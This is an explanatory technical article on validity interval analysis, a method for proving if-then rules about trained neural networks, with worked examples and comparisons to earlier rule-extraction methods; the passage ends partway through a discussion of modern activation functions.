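# Validity interval analysis: extracting provably correct if-then rules from trained neural networks

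## Rule extraction before 1993: searching for rules and testing them

Validity interval analysis (VIA) is a method for proving that a trained neural network assigns the same class to every input in a stated region, and for building if-then rules from such proofs. Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist then at the University of Bonn, published it between 1993 and 1995. VIA is a form of rule extraction, which tries to describe what a trained network does in a form people can read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 rule-extraction papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They dated the first method to 1988 and found that a large share of the work was from the 1990s.

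*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains why trained networks are hard to read. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. The effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, so no single parameter shows it, and one internal unit may help represent several unrelated features. This matters most where a wrong answer has serious consequences or where somebody is owed an explanation. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) mentions aircraft, power stations, medicine and credit scoring, where a refused applicant may have a legal right to reasons.

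### A small network, and what counts as a rule

A feed-forward network consists of units in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the outputs, and any layers between them are hidden layers. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. For an input unit the activation is simply the input value. Every other unit i computes its activation in two steps from the units k that feed into it:

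net_i = Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i

x_i = σ(net_i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−net_i))

Here x_k is the activation of unit k, w_ik is the weight on the connection from k to i, and θ_i is a constant called the bias. The sum net_i is the net input. The transfer function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any net input to a value between 0 and 1. A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, 5 gives about 0.99, and −3 gives about 0.05. Training sets the weights and biases, and rule extraction does not change them.

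A decision procedure turns activations into a class. With two classes and one output unit, the usual procedure assigns the input to class C when the output activation exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to requiring that the output unit's net input be positive, because the sigmoid is always increasing and equals 0.5 at zero. With several classes, there is usually one output unit per class, and the input is assigned to the class whose unit has the largest activation.

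An extracted rule is a condition on the inputs that guarantees a class. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun writes such rules as "if the input lies in some box, then the class is C", where a box is a region given by one interval per input. Rules about true-or-false inputs also fit this form. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "x1" fixes the first input at 1, "not x5" fixes the fifth at 0, and an input that the rule leaves out may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A rule that joins its conditions with "and" is called conjunctive.

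A rule is valid if the network gives class C to every input that satisfies the condition, and a single exception makes it invalid. Not everyone in the field asked for this much. Craven defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions, which leaves room for exceptions. Four terms keep these aims apart:

- A rule test is sound if it never accepts a rule that the network breaks.
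- A rule test is complete if it accepts every rule that the network obeys.
- The coverage of a set of rules is the share of the input space, or of the data, to which at least one rule applies.
- The fidelity of a set of rules is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same class.

(The surveys are not uniform here. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" for what the list above calls coverage.)

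Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every rule, and completeness alone by accepting every rule. For true-or-false inputs, running the network on every combination of inputs the rule covers is both sound and complete, but a rule that leaves 30 inputs open covers more than a billion combinations. With real-valued inputs, no finite number of runs is enough.

### A worked example

Craven illustrates the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs and one output unit, with no hidden layer. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and the bias is −9. The output is true when the net input is positive.

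The rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then true" is valid because the net input is positive whatever x3 and x4 are. The inputs in the condition contribute 6 + 4 + 0, and the bias brings this down to 1. Input x3 can add 0 or 4, and x4 adds nothing because its weight is zero, so the net input lies between 1 and 5. (Craven's text gives 6 as the most x3 and x4 can add together. With these weights it is 4, but the rule is valid either way.)

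Dropping any one of the three conditions breaks it:

| Condition | Fixed part of the net input | What the open inputs add | Net input | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, not x5 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | yes |
| x1, x2 | 1 | −4 to 4 | −3 to 5 | no |
| x1, not x5 | −3 | 0 to 8 | −3 to 5 | no |
| x2, not x5 | −5 | 0 to 10 | −5 to 5 | no |

A valid rule is maximally general if removing any of its conditions makes it invalid. Finding these rules is enough, because every other valid conjunctive rule just adds conditions to one of them. The example network has three maximally general rules for the class "true": "x1 and x2 and x3", "x1 and x3 and not x5", and the rule above.

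The network has 32 possible inputs, and its output is true for 8 of them. Each of the three rules applies to 4 inputs, and because they overlap, together they apply to exactly those 8. Their coverage is 25%, and with "otherwise false" added their fidelity is 100%. With the same default, the first rule alone has a coverage of 12.5% and a fidelity of 87.5%, even though it misses half of the positive cases.

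### Searching for candidates

Most early methods treated extraction as a search. They generated candidate rules, tested each one against the network, and kept those that passed. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. In a conjunctive rule, each true-or-false input can appear as it is, appear negated, or not appear at all, so n inputs allow 3^n conditions, which is 243 for the five-input example and about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. The search also can't stop at the first solution, as an ordinary search can, because it has to find all, or most, of the maximally general rules.

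Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published one of the first such methods in 1988. It starts with short conditions and works towards longer ones, and by Craven's account it keeps the search small in two ways. It sets a ceiling on the number of positive conditions and another on the number of negated ones, and it considers only combinations that occur somewhere in the training data. A ceiling of k conditions in all leaves

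Σ C(n, i) · 2^i, for i from 0 to k

candidates, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For 20 inputs and at most three conditions this comes to 9,921. The price is that any rule needing a fourth condition is out of reach.

Their test, which runs the network twice, has a more serious problem. In the first run, the inputs that the rule requires to be true are set to 1 and all others to 0, and the network must output the rule's class. In the second run, the inputs that the rule requires to be false are also set to 1, and the network must give a different answer. The method accepts the rule if both conditions hold.

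This can go wrong in a one-layer network with weights 3, −2, −2 and −2 and a bias of −2. Its only maximally general rule for "true" is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4". If the search allows only two negated conditions, it may try "x1 and not x2 and not x3". The first run gives a net input of 1, the second gives −3, and the rule passes. But the rule is wrong, because the net input is −1 when x1 and x4 are true and the other two are false. Craven attributes such errors to the limit on negated conditions. The test is weak even without that limit, because the second run uses an input the rule doesn't cover, so the method checks only one of the inputs the rule does cover, however many there are.

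### Taking the network apart

Another way to shrink the search is to work on one unit at a time. If a unit's inputs lie between 0 and 1, an input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, so the search can skip its negation. For an input with a negative weight, the search needs to try only the negation. This cuts the number of candidates from 3^n to 2^n. The sizes of the weights can rule out more candidates. In Craven's example, x1 has the largest weight, and since x1 alone cannot guarantee a positive net input, no other single condition can.

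Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call these methods "subset" algorithms because they look for subsets of a unit's incoming weights that are enough to switch it on regardless of the rest. They regarded these algorithms as the published state of the art and aimed to beat them. The number of subsets doubles with every extra connection, so an exact search suits only small networks. Limiting the number of conditions helps, but a limit that suits one problem may not suit another. In one of their problems, from molecular biology, the lowest safe limit could have required examining more than 100,000 sets. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules per unit instead, and still got about 300 rules for each of their two real-world problems.

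Unit-by-unit extraction also assumes that each hidden unit is either on or off, with an activation near 1 or near 0, but Craven points out that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. Small weights that the rules leave out can also add up. Towell and Shavlik accept that rules extracted in this way will describe things the network does not do and leave out things it does. These errors were acceptable to them because they wanted a readable approximation, but they make the method unsuitable for anyone who wants a guarantee that the rules are correct.

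### Gallant's forward interval test

The idea that led to sound tests came from expert systems, programs that give advice, such as medical diagnoses, often with some facts missing. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, describes MACIE, a program that stores its knowledge in a neural network. When some inputs are unknown, MACIE calculates how much they could still change the result.

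Gallant's example has three inputs, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and three possible conclusions, from which the program chooses the one with the highest weighted sum. With only the second input known, the third conclusion has a sum of 4 and the second conclusion a sum of −3, a gap of 7. The two conclusions have such similar weights on the unknown inputs that these inputs can change the gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 + 4| = 2, so the program can already rule out the second conclusion. It then asks for the third input, which is enough to decide between the remaining two conclusions without the first input.

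Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, gives the general form from Gallant's work of 1988. The value of a unit is settled as soon as

|Σ w_ij u_j over the known inputs| > Σ |w_ij| over the unknown inputs

where u_j is the value of input j. The same inequality yields rules. The program lists the inputs that contributed to a conclusion, largest weight first, and adds them to an if-then rule until their combined weight exceeds that of the inputs it has not used. Doctors who looked at the rules from a medical network found them reasonable, Baron reports.

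With hidden layers the unknown quantities are no longer only inputs. Gallant (1993), in *Neural network learning and expert systems*, deals with this case by passing intervals forward through the network, a procedure that Craven summarises. The inputs named in the rule get their fixed values, and every other input gets the whole range it could take. For each unit in the next layer one then computes the lowest and the highest possible net input. If input k lies between a_k and b_k, these are

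lowest = θ + Σ w_k a_k over the positive weights + Σ w_k b_k over the negative weights

highest = θ + Σ w_k b_k over the positive weights + Σ w_k a_k over the negative weights

The net input is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the top. In Craven's network with the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5", x1 and x2 are fixed at 1, x5 is fixed at 0, and the other two inputs range from 0 to 1. The lowest net input is −9 + 6 + 4 = 1 and the highest is −9 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 5. If the output unit has a sigmoid, applying it to these two values gives the range of the activation, about 0.73 to 0.99, because the sigmoid always rises. The whole range is above 0.5, so the test accepts the rule. In a deeper network, the intervals of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, up to the output.

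This test is sound because, as Corbett-Clark notes about interval analysis in general, the computed interval always contains every value the network can produce, and often more. If the whole interval lies on the correct side of the threshold, no input in the box can be an exception.

The test is not complete, because it treats the units within each layer after the input layer as independent of one another. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two identical hidden units, each with weight 4 and bias −2. Both activations range from about 0.12 to 0.88. The output unit has weight 1 on the first hidden unit, weight −1 on the second, and bias 0.5. The two activations are always equal, so their contributions cancel and the net input is 0.5 for every x. The rule "always true" is therefore valid. But the interval calculation allows the first activation to be 0.12 while the second is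 0.88, which gives a minimum net input of about −0.26, so the test does not accept the rule.

The extracted rules may instead be narrower than necessary, as Craven says. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 gives each half a lowest net input of about 0.12, and the test accepts both halves. The result is correct, but it uses two rules where one would be enough. With many inputs and hidden units, the number of splits can become unmanageable.

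### Where these methods sit in the surveys

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, introduced a classification that the field has kept; Alsowail (2026) still uses its three main categories. They depend on how much of the network's inside a method uses:

- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and derive rules from its inputs and outputs alone.
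- Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them into rules for the whole network.
- Eclectic methods examine the units inside the network but produce rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.

The subset algorithms are clearly decompositional, but interval methods are harder to classify. Zilke's 2015 thesis on extracting rules from deep networks lists VIA as pedagogical, although the method uses every weight. By the definitions above, both VIA and Gallant's forward test would be eclectic. Corbett-Clark uses a separate "functional" category for methods that map a range of inputs to a range of outputs, which is probably the most useful description of VIA and Gallant's test.

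### Linear programming

Craven describes VIA as a generalised and more powerful version of Gallant's test. VIA computes its bounds by linear programming instead of by adding up the ends of intervals. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

If two activations, x1 and x2, each lie between 0 and 1 and their sum must be at least 1.5, the allowed pairs form a triangle with corners at (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). A linear expression over a region of this kind always reaches its minimum at a corner. At these corners, 2x1 + x2 equals 2.5, 2 and 3, so its minimum is 2. Using only the lower ends of the two original intervals would give 0, because that calculation leaves out the constraint on the sum.

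The expression can also be a single variable. The smallest value of x1 in the triangle is 0.5, so the interval for x1 shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1], even though the added requirement concerned only the sum. Real problems have too many corners to list, so Thrun used the Simplex algorithm, a standard procedure that moves from corner to corner for as long as the value improves. If the sum had to be at least 2.5, there would be no corners, because no pair of activations between 0 and 1 would qualify, and the algorithm would detect that the requirements contradict each other.

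## How validity interval analysis works, 1993–1995

Unit-by-unit extraction works best when units have few connections and activations close to 0 or 1, and some researchers used special training procedures or architectures to get networks like that. Thrun wanted to extract rules from ordinary networks, without such preparation. Their representations are often distributed, with a feature relevant to the answer corresponding to a pattern across many hidden units, so a rule about one of these units explains very little.

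Thrun's method leaves the trained network as it is and looks for rules that lead from the inputs straight to the class. He argued that requiring networks to be trained with rule extraction in mind would exclude most existing ones, because their designers had rarely considered it. He also thought it would discourage distributed representations, which many people credited for the ability of networks to generalise to new cases. The 1993 technical report *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* describes the method at greater length than the paper on distributed representations, from the 1994 NIPS machine-learning conference.

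### Validity intervals

A validity interval is a lower and an upper bound on the activation of one unit, written [a_i, b_i] for unit i. The default is [0, 1], which amounts to assuming nothing, because a sigmoid's output always lies in that range. Narrower intervals represent assumptions about the input, such as that it lies in a box whose sides are the intervals of the input units, or about the answer, through the interval of an output unit.

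Thrun calls a set of intervals consistent if the network has at least one pattern of activations that lies inside all of them. To check this, VIA narrows the intervals step by step, removing values that conflict with the other intervals. A run ends when the intervals stop changing or when a contradiction appears between them, which proves the set is inconsistent.

### The computation for one weight layer

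VIA works on one weight layer at a time, meaning the connections between two neighbouring layers of units. Thrun calls the earlier layer P, for "preceding", and the later layer S, for "succeeding". The net input of a unit in S is a weighted sum of the activations in P, so it is linear in those activations and linear programming can handle it. The unit then applies a sigmoid to its net input, which makes its own activation a nonlinear function of the activations in P.

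The way around this is to translate the intervals of S back through the sigmoid, from activations to net inputs:

a'_i = σ⁻¹(a_i) and b'_i = σ⁻¹(b_i), where σ⁻¹(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

An activation between 0.5 and 0.9, for example, corresponds to a net input between 0 and about 2.20. An activation bound of 0 becomes minus infinity and a bound of 1 becomes plus infinity, so the default interval [0, 1] puts no limit on the net input. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, the activation lies in its interval exactly when the net input lies in the translated one.

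Every requirement on the weight layer is now a linear inequality in the activations x_k of layer P:

a_k ≤ x_k ≤ b_k for every unit k in P

a'_i ≤ Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i ≤ b'_i for every unit i in S

Together these inequalities describe a region with flat sides, like the triangle in the linear programming example above. VIA finds each new bound by computing how far this region extends in a particular direction.

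In the forward phase it tightens the later layer. For each unit i in S, it uses linear programming to find the smallest and the largest net input anywhere in the region, and then applies the sigmoid:

new a_i = σ(min net_i) and new b_i = σ(max net_i)

In the backward phase it tightens the earlier layer. For each unit k in P, it finds the smallest and the largest value of that unit's own activation anywhere in the region:

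new a_k = min x_k and new b_k = max x_k

In both phases VIA replaces an old bound only if the new one is tighter.

For example, suppose P has two units, both with the interval [0, 1]. Unit A in layer S has weights 1 and 1, a bias of −1.5 and the interval [0.5, 1]. An activation of at least 0.5 requires a net input of at least 0, so x1 + x2 must be at least 1.5, which gives the triangle from before. S also has a unit B with weights 2 and 1, a bias of −2 and the interval [0, 1].

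The net input of B ranges from 0 at the corner (0.5, 1) to 1 at the corner (1, 1), so the forward phase shrinks the interval of B from [0, 1] to about [0.50, 0.73]. It also lowers the upper bound of A to about 0.62, because x1 + x2 can't exceed 2. The backward phase then shrinks the intervals of x1 and x2 to [0.5, 1].

An assumption about A has narrowed B's interval, even though no connection runs between them. Adding up the ends of intervals would miss most of this narrowing. That calculation gives B a lowest net input of −2 with [0, 1] for both inputs, and −0.5 even with the narrower [0.5, 1].

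### Repeated sweeps

A network with one hidden layer has two weight layers, one from the inputs to the hidden units and one from the hidden units to the outputs. In one sweep, VIA applies both phases to each weight layer in turn. It then starts another sweep.

In a network with a single weight layer, one sweep is enough. Each new bound is already the furthest point the region reaches in that direction, so adding it to the list of inequalities removes nothing from the region, and a second sweep would find the same bounds. With more weight layers, repetition matters because the hidden units belong to two weight layers. An assumption about the output narrows the hidden units' intervals in the backward phase of the last weight layer. This affects the inputs only when VIA returns to the first weight layer, and the narrower input intervals may then narrow the hidden units' intervals again.

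Thrun derives convergence from the fact that the intervals can only shrink or stay the same. A lower bound that never falls and cannot pass 1 must approach some limit, and the same holds for upper bounds in the other direction. This does not establish how many sweeps are needed, and the bounds might approach their limits in ever smaller steps. In practice, a program can stop once the changes are negligible. Stopping early is safe because the intervals are correct after every update.

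### Why VIA never discards a possible activation

VIA must not exclude any input for which all the network's activations lie inside the current intervals. At each weight layer, the activations in P satisfy the inequalities on x_k because they lie in their intervals. The net inputs of S satisfy the remaining inequalities because the sigmoid is increasing. The activations in P therefore form a point in the region over which VIA minimises and maximises.

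The value at any point in the region lies between the minimum and maximum over that region, so the new interval still contains the activation in question. This holds for every update, and the case therefore stays inside the intervals however many sweeps VIA performs.

If the inequalities for some weight layer have no solution, this contradiction proves that no input fits the original intervals. The activations of any such input would have to lie in the region the inequalities define, and that region is empty.

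This reasoning works with distributed representations because it does not require hidden units to be nearly on or off, or to have any meaning. However, the network may be unable to produce some of the activations that remain inside the final intervals, because VIA analyzes the weight layers separately.

### The number of linear programmes

VIA solves a separate linear programme for each bound. The network in Thrun's robot-arm experiment has four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs. Each of its two weight layers connects nine units, and each unit has two bounds, so a layer needs 18 linear programmes and a full sweep needs 36. The hidden units count twice because VIA tightens their bounds once for each weight layer.

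In general, if layer l has n_l units, the number per sweep is

2 · Σ (n_l + n_(l+1)), summed over all weight layers

The number of linear programmes per sweep grows only in proportion to the size of the layers, but each programme grows too. In the 4-5-4 network, each has four or five unknowns and at most 18 inequalities. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs needs 420 linear programmes per sweep, and those in its first weight layer have 100 unknowns and up to 300 inequalities. Gallant's forward test needs only one pass of multiplications and additions through the network, with no linear programming.

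Testing one rule requires all this computation, and building a rule takes many tests. Thrun lists speed first among the method's limitations, although he reports that VIA settled reasonably fast in all his experiments and that he extracted rules from larger networks in reasonable time. Maire also notes that refining and checking rules can take a lot of computation in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (2000).

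### Testing a rule by assuming the opposite

To test the rule "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C", Thrun assumes that it has an exception and tries to derive a contradiction. Suppose the network has one output unit and assigns the input to C when the output activation exceeds a threshold Θ. An exception would be an input in the box with an output between 0 and Θ. VIA therefore starts from these intervals:

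- the sides of the box for the input units
- [0, 1] for the hidden units
- [0, Θ] for the output unit

If VIA finds a contradiction, no input in the box has an output of Θ or less, so none belongs to the opposite class and the rule is valid. Thrun words this a little loosely when he writes that a contradiction shows the rule "box → not C" to be incorrect, and that the original rule therefore holds. A single input of class C in the box would make "box → not C" incorrect without proving the original rule.

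If the intervals converge without a contradiction, the rule remains unproved. It may have an exception, or it may be valid but VIA can't confirm it. Zilke's summary instead treats convergence as the sign that a rule is valid. That can't be right for a proof, because if one assumed class C at the output and the intervals converged, this would at most suggest that some input in the box belongs to C.

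The opposite-class assumption also makes VIA stronger than the forward test, because with it the backward phase can narrow the intervals of earlier layers. Without an assumption about the output, the two methods give identical results. The forward phase then minimises each net input over a plain box, so the minimum lies at the ends of the intervals, as in Gallant's formula. The new intervals for the later layer follow from those of the earlier one, so they don't restrict it further, and the backward phase changes nothing. According to Craven, backward propagation is why VIA confirms valid rules that Gallant's test misses.

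The difference is visible in the earlier network where the forward test had to split the range of x in two. Its two hidden units both compute σ(4x − 2), and the output's net input is h1 − h2 + 0.5.

To test the rule "always true", VIA restricts the output's net input to 0 or less, so h1 can be at most h2 − 0.5. Since h2 is at most 0.88, h1 is at most 0.38, which requires x to be at most 0.378. But h1 is also at least 0.12, so h2 is at least 0.62 and x is at least 0.622. No x satisfies both bounds, so VIA proves the rule without splitting anything.

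### A worked example with two inputs

The XOR problem, short for "exclusive or", is to output true when exactly one of two inputs is true. By Zilke's account, Thrun extracted rules from a network for this problem. The following network computes the same function, with weights chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple:

h1 = σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5)

h2 = σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 15)

y = σ(10h1 − 10h2 − 5)

Both hidden units depend on the sum x1 + x2. The activation of h1 exceeds 0.5 when the sum exceeds 0.5, and the activation of h2 does so when the sum exceeds 1.5. The output y exceeds 0.5 when h1 is more than 0.5 above h2, which happens when the sum is between about 0.5 and 1.5. It is about 0.99 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and about 0.01 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1.

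The rule to test is "if x1 and x2 both lie in [0.3, 0.7], then y is above 0.5". For these inputs, x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The smallest output is about 0.91, at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), so the rule is valid.

Forward intervals alone do not confirm the rule. The net input of h1 ranges from 1 to 9, so h1 lies between 0.731 and just under 1. The net input of h2 ranges from −9 to −1, so h2 lies between just over 0 and 0.269. The lowest net input for y is therefore 10 × 0.731 − 10 × 0.269 − 5 = −0.38, but the rule requires it to be positive. These values of h1 and h2 can't occur together, because h1 is 0.731 only when the sum is 0.6 and h2 is 0.269 only when the sum is 1.4.

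VIA adds the assumption that y is at most 0.5. Its net input is then at most 0, which is equivalent to h1 − h2 ≤ 0.5. The intervals develop as follows:

| Stage | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| First sweep, after the input-to-hidden weights | [0.731, 1.000] | [0.000, 0.269] | [0, 0.5] |
| First sweep, after the hidden-to-output weights | [0.731, 0.769] | [0.231, 0.269] | [0.406, 0.5] |
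| Second sweep, input-to-hidden weights | contradiction | contradiction | – |

The decisive step is the backward phase from the output. Since h2 is at most 0.269, h1 can be at most 0.769. Since h1 is at least 0.731, h2 must be at least 0.231. In the second sweep VIA translates these intervals into net inputs:

- h1 in [0.731, 0.769] means a net input between 1 and 1.202, so x1 + x2 lies in [0.600, 0.620].
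- h2 in [0.231, 0.269] means a net input between −1.202 and −1, so x1 + x2 lies in [1.380, 1.400].

The sum can't be in both ranges, so the linear inequalities have no solution, which proves the rule. A full sweep of this small network takes 14 linear programmes, so the contradiction appears in the fifteenth.

The forward test could also have covered this box, but only by splitting it in two. With x1 in [0.3, 0.5] or [0.5, 0.7], the lowest net input of y is about 1.84, so both halves pass.

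Passing plain intervals backwards would have been enough here, without linear programming. Since x2 is between 0.3 and 0.7, the two conditions on the sum require x1 to be both at most 0.320 and at least 0.680, which is impossible. Linear programming makes a difference closer to the class boundary. If both inputs lie in [0.251, 0.749], their sum lies between 0.502 and 1.498, and the rule is still valid, but only barely.

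After the first sweep of this wider box, h1 lies in [0.505, 0.995] and h2 in [0.005, 0.495]. These intervals allow any input sum between 0.971 and 1.029, so there is no contradiction yet. Neither input's interval shrinks, because x1 = 0.251 is still possible with x2 = 0.749, and vice versa. A method that passed back only one interval per input would lose the constraint on the sum and make no further progress.

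VIA keeps that information because its inequalities include the intervals of both hidden units. In the second forward phase, it minimises the net input of h1 subject to the limits on h2. The sum can't fall below 0.971, so h1 must be at least 0.991. The sum also can't exceed 1.029, so h2 is at most 0.009. The difference between them is then at least 0.98, but the assumption allows at most 0.5, and this contradiction proves the rule. Gallant's test fails on this box even after it is cut into four equal quarters, because the lowest net input in two of them is −0.017.

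### What a run shows when the rule is wrong

Suppose x1 can lie anywhere in [0, 0.7] and x2 anywhere in [0.3, 0.7]. The rule "y is above 0.5" is now false, because at (0, 0.3) the sum is only 0.3 and y is about 0.02.

VIA again assumes that y is at most 0.5. After the first sweep, h1 is at most 0.769. In the second sweep, this limits the sum to 0.620, so x1 is at most 0.320 and x2 at most 0.620. Such a small sum makes h2 almost zero, which lowers the limit on h1 to about 0.500. A third sweep narrows x1 to [0, 0.200] and x2 to [0.300, 0.500], and further sweeps change nothing to three decimal places.

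VIA finds no contradiction, so it does not accept the rule. But as Thrun notes, the part that VIA removes from the original intervals is inconsistent with the assumptions. Every exception must therefore lie in the remaining square, which has one seventh of the area of the original box. The network gives the class "true" everywhere else in the box, and this already proves a rule with x1 restricted to [0.201, 0.7]. In this example the square can't get any smaller, because exceptions reach all four of its sides.

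### Several output units

When a network chooses the class whose output unit has the largest activation, no fixed threshold describes the choice. VIA can handle this case because linear programming allows linear conditions other than intervals. Craven gives it as an example of the more general rules that VIA can test.

An exception to a rule for class C would be an input for which some other output unit j has an activation at least as large as that of unit C. If all output units use the same sigmoid, the larger activation belongs to the larger net input, so the condition is equivalent to

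Σ_k (w_jk − w_Ck) x_k + θ_j − θ_C ≥ 0

where the x_k are the activations in the last hidden layer. VIA adds this inequality to those for the last weight layer. Gallant's MACIE compared its possible conclusions by their weighted sums in a similar way, but only in the forward direction.

With more than two classes, the opposite of "C has the largest activation" is that at least one other class has an activation equal to or greater than C's. A set of linear inequalities can't express this, because all of them have to hold at once, and here only one needs to. One solution is to run the analysis separately for each of the other classes. With four classes this takes three runs, and the rule is valid if all three end in a contradiction.

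The same approach works for rules about the output values themselves. Maire describes VIA rules in the form "if the input lies in one box, then the output lies in another". To prove that an output stays between 0.6 and 0.9, one can run VIA twice, assuming first that the output is at most 0.6 and then that it is at least 0.9. If both runs end in a contradiction, the rule is proved.

### Linear conditions on the inputs and m-of-n rules

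Thrun uses boxes as rule conditions in the conference paper to keep it simple, but VIA can also prove rules with arbitrary linear conditions on the inputs. It adds these conditions to the inequalities for the first weight layer in both phases.

The XOR network illustrates how much this can help. Its hidden units depend only on x1 + x2, and the proof for the box [0.3, 0.7] used only the fact that this sum lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The same steps therefore prove the rule "if x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, then y is above 0.5", with each input anywhere in [0, 1]. The new rule covers 64% of the input square, compared with 16% for the box.

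Linear conditions also include m-of-n rules, which Craven mentions among the forms that Thrun tested with VIA. An m-of-n condition holds when at least m of n statements are true. For example, "at least two of x1, x2 and x3" becomes x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. A negated statement such as "not x5" enters the sum as 1 − x5.

Such a rule can replace several ordinary ones. In Craven's five-input network, three conjunctive rules describe the class "true". Each contains x1 and a different pair from three other conditions, so together they are equivalent to the single rule "x1, and at least two of x2, x3 and not x5".

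To test it, one fixes x1 at 1 and adds the inequality x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2, or more simply x2 + x3 − x5 ≥ 1. The net input is

6 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 − 9 = 4(x2 + x3 − x5) − 3

and its minimum under this condition is 4 × 1 − 3 = 1. It is always positive, so the rule is valid. If one assumes the opposite, a net input of 0 or less, x2 + x3 − x5 can be at most 0.75, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 1.

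Separate intervals for each input can't prove this rule in one step. The condition lets x2, x3 and x5 each be 0 or 1, so each has the interval [0, 1], and the lowest net input is −7. That minimum occurs when x2 and x3 are false and x5 is true, which makes all three statements false. The linear inequality excludes this case. It still allows fractions that true-or-false inputs never take, such as x2 = x3 = 0.5 with x5 = 0, but the proof remains sound because it covers more cases than the rule requires.

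## What the method assumes and when it misses a true rule

The examples so far assumed that the network's weights can be read, its transfer function is monotonic, its inputs have known limits, and the arithmetic is exact. Small sigmoid networks come close to meeting all four conditions, but many current networks don't. Even when a network meets them all, VIA can fail to prove a rule that the network obeys.

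### Access to the weights

VIA needs every weight and bias, because these are the coefficients of its linear inequalities. It therefore doesn't work on a model behind an online service that returns only answers.

The arrangement of the units matters much less. Thrun described the method for layered networks with full connections between neighbouring layers, but only to keep the presentation simple. He noted that it also applies to partially connected and non-layered networks, and to recurrent ones, where units can feed back into earlier units. The conference paper doesn't examine the recurrent case.

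Surveys of rule extraction can be misleading about this requirement. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) and Zilke's thesis both list VIA as pedagogical. So does Tameru Hailesilassie's review, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), shortly after explaining that pedagogical methods do not analyse the weights.

Two later papers do the same and also describe the method inaccurately. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) presents VIA as a search for the intervals with the most correlation between input and output, but VIA computes no correlations. *NN2Rules* (2022) groups it with methods that sample points from a black box, then describes how it finds each neuron's minimum and maximum by linear programming but omits the backward phase.

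El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify VIA as eclectic and as specific to neural networks, which is more accurate. The disagreement probably arises because the categories combine two separate questions, whether a method uses the network's internal structure and whether its rules refer to hidden units. VIA uses the internal structure, but its rules refer only to inputs and classes.

### Transfer functions old and new

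VIA translates activation intervals back into net-input intervals. Thrun notes in a footnote that this requires a monotonic transfer function, meaning one that never switches between increasing and decreasing. If the function is also continuous and strictly increasing, like the logistic sigmoid, each activation corresponds to exactly one net input, so the translation is exact.

A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the net input exceeds zero, is monotonic but not continuous. A unit that uses it is on when its net input is strictly greater than 0, but linear programming can't express a strict inequality. Using "at least 0" instead keeps the test sound, though VIA may miss a rule whose proof depends on excluding a net input of exactly 0.

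Common components of current networks compare as follows:

| Component | What it does | Does it fit VIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional layers | Weighted sums with fixed weights | Yes |
| Sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent | Strictly increasing | Yes |
| ReLU | Flat below zero, then increasing | Yes, with care at zero |
| GELU | Decreasing, then increasing | Only with extra bounds or separate cases |
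| Attention | Multiplies activations by each other | Only with extra bounds |

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs the net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An activation of 0 can therefore come from any net input at or below 0. Suppose the net input is 2x − 1, with x between 0 and 1, and VIA has narrowed the activation to [0, 0.4]. The upper bound limits 2x − 1 to at most 0.4, so x is at most 0.7, but the lower bound does not restrict x.

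With ReLU, a lower bound of 0 on the activation must become a lower bound of minus infinity on the net input, because every negative net input also gives an activation of 0. Positive bounds stay as they are. If a program instead used a lower bound of 0 on the net input, it would require x to be at least 0.5 and discard every smaller x, although these all give an activation of 0, which the interval allows. It could then accept false rules as proven. ReLU also has no upper limit, so the default interval of a hidden unit runs from 0 to infinity instead of from 0 to 1.

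GELU, common in language models, multiplies the net input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. As the net input increases, GELU falls from near 0 to about −0.17 at a net input of −0.75, then rises. This change of direction causes problems in both phases.

In the forward phase, suppose the net input lies between −1.5 and −0.25. GELU is about −0.10 at both ends but dips to −0.17 between them, so applying it only to the ends gives an interval of almost no width that misses the dip. Checking the turning point as well easily fixes this. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that interval bounds can be computed efficiently for any function made up of finitely many monotonic pieces, including GELU.

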